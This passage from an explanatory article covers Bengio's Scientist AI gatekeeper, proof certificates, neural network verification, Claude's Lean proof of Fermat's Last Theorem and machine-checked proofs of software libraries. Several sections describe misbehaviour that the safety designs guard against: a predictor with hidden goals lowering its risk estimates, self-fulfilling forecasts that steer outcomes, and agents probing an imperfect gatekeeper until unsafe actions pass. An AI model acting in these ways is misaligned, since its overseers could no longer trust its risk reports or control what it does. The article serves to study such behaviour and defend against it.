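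The theorem doesn't rule out these failures. Each hidden list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and there is no guarantee if α is above 1 in 1,024. The settings that give a useful guarantee therefore probably reject nearly everything. The researchers list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

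### Scientist AI

A computer can go through all 1,024 theories of the slot machine, but not every theory of the real world. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, described the work on the Alignment Forum as "maths plus some toy experiments" and expected readers to object that the hard part is getting the Bayesian oracle, the system that supplies the posteriors.

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with philanthropic money, hopes to build such a system, called Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) describes the system's intended use as a guardrail for other AI systems. An ordinary language model could also estimate the risk of an action, but it might have its own goals and give low estimates for actions that served those goals. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI can be made safe if honesty can be built into it.

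*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives the detailed argument. Its design centres on a predictor, a neural network that receives a question and some context and returns a probability. A second network, the explainer, can propose unobserved facts that might be relevant to the answer. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a sketch of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each explanation is, and the system averages over several of them. Ordinary, readable code selects which answers to release.

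### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn to continue human text, so they learn to imitate what people say, including when people lie or pursue their own interests. LawZero wants the predictor to explain such text instead of imitating it.

Before training, software would therefore rewrite almost every source as a record that someone said something. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record that the society said this in 2025, not that the statement is true. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements would appear as plain facts.

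Whenever the data contain "A said X", the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor then learns to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields where the data consist almost entirely of claims. A user could ask whether a drug is safe, separately from whether its manufacturer would say so, and get different estimates.

This assumes that facts are usually the simplest explanation of what people say. For example, a drug's real side effects can explain complaints from thousands of patients who have never met. But a widely shared mistake can also explain thousands of similar statements. The researchers treat their assumption as something to test. They specify what the rewriting software must achieve but leave the algorithm to later work.

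### Consequence invariance

A predictor can also acquire goals if its training rewards the effects of its answers. Suppose developers release several versions of a predictor and keep the one whose forecasts come true most often. One version might forecast that a bank will fail, causing customers to withdraw their money and the bank to collapse. The developers would then be selecting for self-fulfilling forecasts.

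LawZero would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and forbid rewarding it, or choosing between versions of it, based on what happens after release. The predictor would still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Later events can be included in the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

Consequence invariance is a mathematical version of this rule. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answers after possible futures are swapped, provided that the swap leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged and the questions are changed to match. The exact posterior has this property.

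Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line. The probability that it moves right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could choose among them to steer the marker. It could bring the marker to +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is right of +5.

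Consequence invariance prevents this. If left and right are interchangeable under the prior, a predictor that announces 3/4 at −2 must announce 1/4 at +2, but steering towards +5 would require 3/4 at both. The predictor may still steer towards 0, because exchanging left and right leaves 0 where it is. Consequence invariance therefore protects only against steering towards goals that some exchange of futures would move. The researchers don't analyse how many real harms meet this condition.

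A partly trained predictor makes lopsided mistakes, so it will rarely be consequence-invariant itself. The researchers therefore apply the requirement to training, which must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour.

### The main theorem

Before the system releases an answer, its gatekeeper estimates the probability of harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by more than a threshold, the system withholds it. For example, doubling a risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69, and so does an increase from 10% to 18%. The method assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency.

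This gatekeeper averages over theories rather than using the cautious theory. With the same posteriors for the pipe, it would start from 0.041 instead of 0.4. Developers could compensate with a stricter threshold, but the 2024 bounds don't automatically apply.

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than an acceptable amount over its whole deployment, despite the gatekeeper. The researchers group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. They then prove that

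probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 1 in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. The more important question is whether C and R are small, which the researchers address with arguments instead of measurements.

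The example given for R is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1 in 100 predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 mistakes.

It is very doubtful that the mistakes are independent. A predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1 in 100 predictors had this fault, R would be at least 1 in 100. The researchers call their number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that R may be much larger if common variations between predictors affect harmful cases. But without independence, there is little reason to expect R to be astronomically small.

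For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, for example if the same simplification improved most answers and hid one kind of danger. They suggest testing whether information available during training, such as how the loss responds to small changes, can identify dangerous predictors among those with similar losses.

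They also describe how to try to refute a claim that R is small by collecting predictors with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it. With a large network, even collecting the predictors would be difficult, because random settings almost never produce one with a low loss.

Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior. If a gatekeeper using the exact posterior is safe, the system is also safe in the limit. But this result doesn't cover any predictor that people could train, and it assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

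### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem measures danger using the posterior, which may differ from what would really happen. If the data contain too little information about a new pathogen, the exact posterior may underestimate its danger, and a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will still count as safe. The safety case does not cover mistakes caused by insufficient data.

So are people who misuse an honest predictor, attackers who design questions to mislead it, several predictors that interact, and AI agents built on it. The case also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or priors to steer the result.

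LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges most of these limits and says the argument is not an absolute guarantee. It also concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, there can still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness. With the slot machine, for example, the most cautious gatekeepers prevented deaths by rejecting almost every arm.

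The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it described as essential to training and evaluating core components at scale. MATS, a research training programme, invites applicants on its *LawZero* page to work on separating claims from facts and on estimating uncertainty. No one seems to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI yet, so the best experimental evidence for this approach still comes from the slot machine.

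### Criticism and replies

The predictor might not report everything it has learned. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts this but argues that the predictor won't lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. The explainer must also put its reasons into words, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could still contain beliefs that it can't express in words. Unreported knowledge is tolerable for a gatekeeper if it leads to an uncertain answer and a rejection, but dangerous if it leads to a low estimate of harm.

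*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The July 2026 design addresses the second point by requiring the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. If an answer would change the outcome, the surrounding code looks for a probability that stays correct after it is released. If there are several, as in the bank example, the code chooses by written rules, for example by preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

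The reply to the first point is less complete. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would have to show up either in the explanations or as a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which they expect to be rare. This again depends on C and R.

Approximation errors may be a more immediate problem. The researchers' accuracy results hold only in the limit, and they accept that a predictor with finite training can be overconfident on rare questions. Such errors would do little damage if questions arrived at random, but an AI agent that proposes many actions and learns which ones pass will tend to find the errors, just as planners find the faults in a simulator. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2024, and the safety case of July 2026 leaves adversarial questions to later work.

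Critics also doubt that Scientist AI will arrive in time to matter. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, reports the critics' view that leading AI systems are advancing too fast and would cost too much to match. The July design makes catching up harder because it calls for training the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. Bengio answers that the new architecture need not cost more and that developers could build it step by step. Adapted language models could also provide some early evidence, although the safety case wouldn't cover them.

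Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would answer the complaint that customers want agents. However, an agent that chooses actions by the predictor's ratings would also tend to exploit the predictor's errors.

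## Finding and checking a proof certificate

If an AI submits enough outputs to an imperfect predictor or simulator, it will eventually find one that looks safer than it is. Repeated attempts don't help against a correct proof checker, because it rejects every invalid proof. But the AI can still exploit mistakes in the world model or the specification.

The tank's owner could therefore ask the AI for a proof certificate along with its pumping rule. A proof certificate is a mathematical object that a small program can check. If the certificate is valid, the rule meets the limit.

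### Why the owner doesn't have to trust the AI

Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97, no matter who found it or how. In the same way, an AI that nobody understands can search for a certificate, and a simple checker can test whether it is valid.

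The checker has to be sound, meaning it never accepts a false proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between methods that limit false acceptances whatever the AI does and methods that limit only the average error over some set of tasks. A gatekeeper needs the first kind, because an AI could concentrate on the tasks where the checker is weakest.

A proof can also take the form of a conversation, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In a classic example, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. They either swap the balls behind their back or leave them as they are, then ask a friend whether they swapped them. A friend who couldn't see a difference would guess right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Researchers have trained "self-proving" AI models to answer a fixed verifier's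 questions about each of their outputs. People had to write that verifier by hand, so *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training neural networks as verifiers, though a trained verifier can make mistakes.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel is the part that checks whether a proof is correct. Kernels are usually a few thousand lines long, short enough for experts to examine closely.

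Each step of a formal proof names a rule or an earlier theorem and the objects it applies to. The kernel puts those objects into the theorem, checks that the proof supplies everything the theorem requires, and compares the result with the statement given in the step. For example, to apply the theorem "if n is even, then n² is even" to the number 6, the proof must show that 6 is even. If it shows that 8 is even instead, the kernel rejects the step, although the step's conclusion, that 36 is even, is true.

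Programs that search for proofs, including AI systems, work outside the kernel. If one produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the program has to try again.

The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so the owner also has to check which axioms a proof uses. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones. An unfinished proof can contain the placeholder "sorry", which shows up as an extra axiom. In 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel to build a joke "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. An extra axiom revealed that the proof was fake, and Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

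### A certificate for the tank

For the tank with p = 0.25, the AI could submit the function

V(x) = 3^(x − 10),

where x is the water level. V is 1 at level 10, 1/3 at level 9, 1/9 at level 8, and so on down to 1/6,561 at level 2, where each episode starts. The checker has to confirm three conditions.

1. V is never negative. This is true because every power of 3 is positive.
2. V is at least 1 when the tank overflows. At level 10, V = 3^0 = 1.
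3. V doesn't rise on average in one step. With probability 0.25 the water rises and V triples. With probability 0.75 the water falls and V drops to a third. The average after one step is therefore 0.25 × 3V(x) + 0.75 × V(x)/3 = 0.75V(x) + 0.25V(x) = V(x).

These conditions limit the risk because they cap the expected number of overflows. If 6,561,000 tanks all start at level 2, each has a V of 1/6,561, so their values add up to 1,000. By the third condition, the expected total never rises above 1,000, however long the tanks run. Each tank that overflows contributes 1 to the total, and by the first condition no other tank contributes less than 0. The expected number of overflows is therefore at most 1,000, or 1 in 6,561 tanks. That is about 1.5 in 10,000, which is below the owner's limit of 2 in 10,000, so the rule passes.

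A function that doesn't rise on average is called a supermartingale. V gives a slightly higher figure than the exact answer of 1 in 7,381, because it is 1/59,049 instead of 0 when the water reaches its target. The function (V(x) − V(0))/(1 − V(0)) corrects for this and gives the exact answer.

The checker only looks at single steps from levels 1 to 9, yet the bound covers episodes of any length.

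An AI that wanted to make its rule look better, or worse, could submit a different base:

| Proposed certificate | Average after one step | Bound from level 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(x − 10) | 0.875 V(x) | 1 in 256 | Valid, but too loose to show that the rule meets the limit |
| 3^(x − 10) | V(x) | 1 in 6,561 | Valid, and the rule passes |
| 4^(x − 10) | 1.1875 V(x) | None | Invalid, because V rises on average |

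If the third function were valid, it would prove that the risk is only 1 in 65,536, which is false. The checker can reject it with one line of arithmetic.

### A certificate that doesn't require knowing p

If the owner knows only that p is at most 0.30, the AI can submit

V(x) = (7/3)^(x − 10).

The first two conditions hold as before. For the third, the average after one step is V(x) multiplied by

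p × 7/3 + (1 − p) × 3/7.

This multiplier grows with p, so the worst case is p = 0.30, where the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The certificate is therefore valid for a nondeterministic model in which p can take any value up to 0.30 and can change from one step to the next.

The bound from level 2 is (3/7)^8, or about 1.1 in 1,000. That is more than five times the limit, so the owner can't accept the rule on this evidence. A better certificate wouldn't help, because none can prove a bound below the true value, which is 9.3 in 10,000 for p = 0.30. Covering every p up to 0.30 means the owner has to reject a rule that would be safe enough at 0.25.

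The owner could accept a less robust certificate. The function 2.9^(x − 10) is valid for every p up to 0.256 and gives a bound of 1 in 5,002, just inside the limit. But the owner would have to know p to within about 0.006, which takes roughly 20,000 observed steps instead of the 7,200 needed for 0.01. Or the AI could propose a stronger pump that keeps p at or below 0.25 in all conditions, and the original certificate would be enough.

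### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Other properties need other kinds of certificate. A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches a harmful state. It is a function of the system's state that is below a threshold at the start and above it in every harmful state, and whose value can't cross the threshold as the system runs.

No barrier certificate exists for the current tank, because enough rises in a row can always make it overflow. But suppose the owner adds an emergency pump that always lowers the water by one level when it reaches level 7. The function can then be the water level, with 7 as the threshold. The water can rise to 7 at most from any lower level, and it always falls from 7, so it never reaches 10, whatever the value of p.

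A Lyapunov certificate is a function that keeps decreasing until the system reaches its target, which proves that the system settles there. In the original tank, the water level falls by an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 levels per step, so an episode starting at level 2 lasts at most 2/0.5 = 4 steps on average.

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses one function for both purposes. Its value starts at no more than 1, is at least λ (a number greater than 1) in every harmful state, and falls on average by a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target or a harmful state. By the same argument as for the tank, the chance of harm is at most 1/λ.

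### Training a neural network to be a certificate

The only thing the AI had to find for the tank was the number 3. For a robot or a computer chip, nobody may be able to guess a suitable formula, so researchers train a neural network to act as the function V. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Simulate the system and record individual steps.
2. Train the network until it meets the conditions on every recorded step.
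3. Have a solver search all possible states for one where a condition fails.
4. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and go back to step 2. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

The solver is essential because the recorded steps may leave out the dangerous states. There is about a two in three chance that none of 1,000 simulated tank episodes reaches level 9. A network trained on such data could learn a V that is close to 0 at every level up to 9 and 1 at level 10. The solver would reject this V as proof that the tank almost never overflows, returning level 9 as a counterexample because the average V one step later is at least 0.25. If training then raises V(9) to 0.25, level 8 fails, because the average V one step after level 8 is now at least 0.06. The corrections continue down the levels until V has a suitable slope throughout.

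*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) also points out that penalising a barrier network for violations at sampled states doesn't make it a certificate. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) uses the full loop to find supermartingales, producing both a trained network and a sound bound on the probability. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends these certificates to systems that change continuously, such as a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright despite random disturbances.

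The loop of training and checking can be slow. The older tool FOSSIL often needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids a separate check by training on whole sets of states instead of single points, so the certificate is valid if the training converges.

Another way to save work is to reuse the value function that many reinforcement learning systems compute anyway. It estimates how much reward a system will collect from each state, usually giving less weight to later rewards. If the system gets its reward at a target that it is certain to reach, the value rises on average as the system approaches. A constant minus the value therefore falls on average, as a certificate of arrival requires. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale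 Certificates*, prove this for a broad class of systems and properties. They tested it only on a small grid world, where they could calculate the values exactly. A value function learned by a neural network is only approximate, so it would still need checking.

### What neural certificates can handle

Some of the best results are for computer chips. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, trained networks to certify that circuits behave correctly for ever. One example is a circuit that fills a buffer with seven packets, empties it and starts again. To prove that the buffer always becomes full again, the network learned a countdown that starts at 14 just after the buffer has been full and reaches 1 when the buffer is next full. The countdown falls at every step and can't fall for ever, so the buffer must eventually fill up.

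The researchers tested their method on 194 tasks based on ten circuit designs, using networks with only 13 neurons in their hidden layers. It completed 180 tasks within five hours each, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools and 117 and 57 for two academic ones. It failed on all ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training got stuck. It also took a few minutes on some easy tasks that the other tools finished in less than a second.

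Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample. On 97% of the tasks, checking the network with the solver took longer than training it. The solver had to search an enormous number of states for a counterexample, which is much more work than following the steps of a finished proof. This search was still easier than the one the conventional tools had to do.

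The number of variables is a more serious obstacle. If a method divides the range of each variable into ten parts, it must check 1,000 regions for three variables and 10^20 for twenty. The neural certificates described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) are for systems with two to six variables. The competition's organisers allowed about 90 seconds for each certificate.

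Certification can work on much larger systems if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a road network with 1,000. Competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. Both systems are monotone, which for roads means that starting with more traffic never leads to less traffic later. If the busiest case in a region stays below the danger level, every quieter case in that region does too, so the method only has to check the extremes. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables.

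Many systems aren't monotone. Braking harder can prevent a collision with the car in front but cause one with the car behind. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the larger system may allow combinations that never occur in the real one, and these can make a safe system impossible to certify.

### Combining certificates

Engineers can also split a large problem into parts and certify each one. Žikelić and colleagues represent a task as a graph of smaller tasks, such as getting from one room to the next without hitting anything. They train a separate policy and certificate for each small task they need, then join the policies into a route. They tested this in a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances.

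The certificates can be combined only if each one covers every state in which the previous stage can end. The risks also add up, so if a robot has to cross five rooms and has a certified 99% chance of crossing each safely, the guarantee for the whole route is only about 95%. A 99% guarantee for the whole route requires about 99.8% per room. Žikelić and colleagues therefore proved that their certificates imply a higher probability of success than earlier work had shown.

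Combining certificates is harder when they must hold at the same time. A drone might have one barrier certificate for avoiding a neighbour on its left and another for avoiding a neighbour on its right. Each can be valid by itself, but if both neighbours close in, there may be no movement that satisfies both. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, which builds on work that reuses one trained barrier for many agents, assumes that such a movement exists and leaves the proof to other work. ARIA's toolkit is meant to extend certificates to more kinds of system.

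### Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest demonstration so far of untrusted AI searching for a proof is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which took 129 pages, in 1995. Mathematicians at Imperial College London began translating a proof into Lean in 2024. They have funding until 2029 for a first phase, which would still assume some older results.

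In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take five months. People set some priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Claude's agents produced about six billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models write.

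Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. According to Anthropic, the successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me arranges theorems in a tree, so an agent can prove a theorem by assuming the ones below it while other agents work on those. The whole tree was complete when the agents proved the last open theorem.

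The agents made many mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such errors waste effort, but they can't make the final proof wrong, because the kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma.

Anthropic still didn't rely on the platform's checks. The platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team rebuilt everything as a single project that would fail if it used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three. A second tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again. A separately written kernel also accepted the proof. Checking took less compute than the search, but a full build still takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GB of memory.

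The project shows that AI can now write formal proofs on a scale that people couldn't manage. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can find new arguments, because Claude was following a known proof. Anthropic contrasts it with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics.

Proofs like this can also take a lot of work to maintain. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Fermat's Last Theorem will never change, but an AI-designed controller may change every month, and each update could require a new proof.

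### Large neural networks

Proofs are much harder to find if the output is itself a large neural network, such as one that steers a car using camera images.

Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Their competition included a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with about 13,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check, and some runs never finished. Entrants in 2026 had under two minutes to check each property. The competition's image-recognising transformers, which are small versions of the type of network behind chatbots, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, while some language models have around a trillion.

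The properties are also modest. For the transformers, the task is to prove that changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range doesn't change the network's answer. Even on six networks trained to make such proofs easier, the leading verifier left about 5% of 60,000 tasks unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

The verifiers' answers are often not certificates either. When a verifier reports that a property fails, it supplies a counterexample that anyone can confirm by running the network. The competition's organisers have no comparable way to confirm a report that a property holds. They penalise such a report heavily if another entrant finds a valid counterexample, and one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. The lack of certificates matters more now that AI writes verifiers too. Claude largely wrote the 2026 runner-up in two months.

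*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automatic drug-delivery system, has the same gap. Its network verifier passes results to the proof assistant as axioms instead of proofs, so the kernel can check everything derived from those results but not the results themselves.

### Properties that nobody can state

Fermat's Last Theorem was a good target partly because its statement fits on one line and uses only concepts that Lean's main library already defines. People can therefore know what Claude proved without reading the 13 million lines. A safety theorem about the tank is longer because it has to include the world model, but the owner can still read it. Nobody knows how to write a theorem stating that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, so even a perfect proof finder couldn't prove it.

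One of the competition's benchmarks, which illustrates what tends to happen instead, uses small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated reworded versions of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their lists of numbers, and asked for a proof that the network classifies every point in the box the same way. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't apply if a user words the request in a way that falls outside the box.

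## Machine-checked proofs about real software

Formal proof has gone furthest in software, where a good world model is easiest to get. A program's world consists mainly of a processor and the program's input. The processor's designers publish a manual that defines what each instruction does. A proof can allow the input to be any sequence of bytes, so nobody has to guess how likely each input is. By contrast, the tank's owner had to measure p, and nobody can write an accurate model of everyone who uses a chatbot.

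### From person-years to weeks

The best-known early success is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so an error in it can endanger everything else on the machine. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished a proof that seL4's C code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. That is about half a working day per line of C. At that rate, a library of 50,000 lines would take about 115 person-years.

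The US military research agency DARPA tested whether such software could withstand attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, engineers installed seL4 and other verified components on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers started with access to one part of its computer system and failed to reach the flight controls. The engineers also ran some unverified programs on board in separate compartments and relied on the kernel to keep them there.

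For years, only organisations with a lot to lose could justify this much work. Amazon's cloud division, for example, verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant of that name, the proof is about 250,000 lines long, and much of it describes the processor, the code and the required properties.

In 2025, AI began to change how much work it takes to verify software. The formal-methods company Galois found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager". In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected verification to become much cheaper, and more necessary because people would rather have AI prove its code correct than review the code themselves. Less than a year later, Claude was writing proofs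 about more than a hundred existing libraries.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered or random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as opening images. For each library, programmers write small test programs, called entry points, that pass the fuzzer's inputs to the library's functions.

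Suppose the tank's controller receives messages from a water-level sensor. The first byte of a message gives the number of readings, n, which can be anything from 0 to 255. The controller copies the readings into a block of memory with 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99:

1. Set i to 0.
2. If i is less than n, copy reading i into slot i, add 1 to i and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If n is above 100, the controller writes past the end of the block and may overwrite the pump's settings. Attackers often use such errors to take over computers. A fuzzer would find this one quickly, because most random first bytes are above 100.

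An engineer can fix the error by making the controller reject any message with n above 100. After that, a fuzzer can only report that it has found no further crashes. To turn the test into a theorem, the engineer states that for every possible message, not just those the fuzzer samples, the controller finishes without writing outside the block.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here it is

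i ≤ n ≤ 100.

This is true at the start, because i is 0 and the controller has already rejected any n above 100. If the controller copies another reading, i must be less than n, so i is at most 99 and the slot exists. i is still at most n after the controller adds 1 to it. The loop must also end, because i rises each time and n doesn't change. This argument covers every message, much as the barrier certificate covered every run of the tank with an emergency pump.

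Without the fix, the proof fails at the start because n could be 101. Testing the code with that value reproduces the bug.

The difference between fuzzing and proof is greatest for bugs with rare triggers. Suppose someone plants a bug that crashes the controller only when a four-byte serial number in the message has one particular value. A random message has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the crash, so 100 million random tests have only about a 2% chance of finding it. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and alter those further, and some look for constants in the code. But they can still miss a trigger that depends on a complicated calculation. A proof that the controller never crashes has to cover every possible message, so nobody can complete it while the bug is there.

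### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem applied this idea to libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results, which include proofs about the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. For each of the 239 entry points, Claude proved a statement of this form:

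for every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(machine, program, x) ends in a normal exit.

A normal exit means the program ends without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers add to stop the program when something has gone wrong). The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all.

The "machine" is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. RISC-V is an open processor design with a comparatively simple set of instructions. The "program" is a single file containing the entry point, the library and any other code they need. It runs as a single thread, so it never does two things at once.

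Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them. They cover the instructions that the processor executes, whereas seL4's original proof covered C code. Compilers sometimes make mistakes when they translate C into instructions, but a proof about the resulting instructions doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 14 times the length of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian-language technology site OpenNET, gives a length of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines per line of C, and one line of C usually becomes several instructions, so Claude's proofs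 are much longer for the same amount of code. The extra length matters little when only a machine has to read them.

While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, OpenNET reports. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A proof about a repaired library doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version. Claude also couldn't find proofs for some entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, together with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

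The biggest limitation is that most people don't run the RISC-V programs Claude verified. As Anthropic acknowledges, they usually run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to shared code when a program starts. The compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the theorems don't apply to the x86 and ARM versions. The theorems are still useful evidence about those versions, since a missing length check in the C code would probably have caused trouble on RISC-V too.

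Two later projects work on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that follows a Linux program on x86 from start to exit. The security firms began the project in mid-September 2026 and published the proof on 30 October. One difficulty was glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before a simple program reaches its own code, glibc typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl, the smaller library in Anthropic's RISC-V programs. The function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl but 316 in glibc, because glibc's programmers optimised it for speed on particular processors.

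For ARM, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified parts of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The verified properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. They include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become private again after such a theft.

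AlphaProof Code is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. An AI agent writes the specifications with human guidance, other agents search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the processor and the required properties. Those lines are 0.4% as long as the proofs but about three times as long as the seL4 code.

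### Testing a verified compression library

The compression library lean-zip allowed a direct test of how well a verified program works in practice. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, created it with Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data below 1 GB and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original data.

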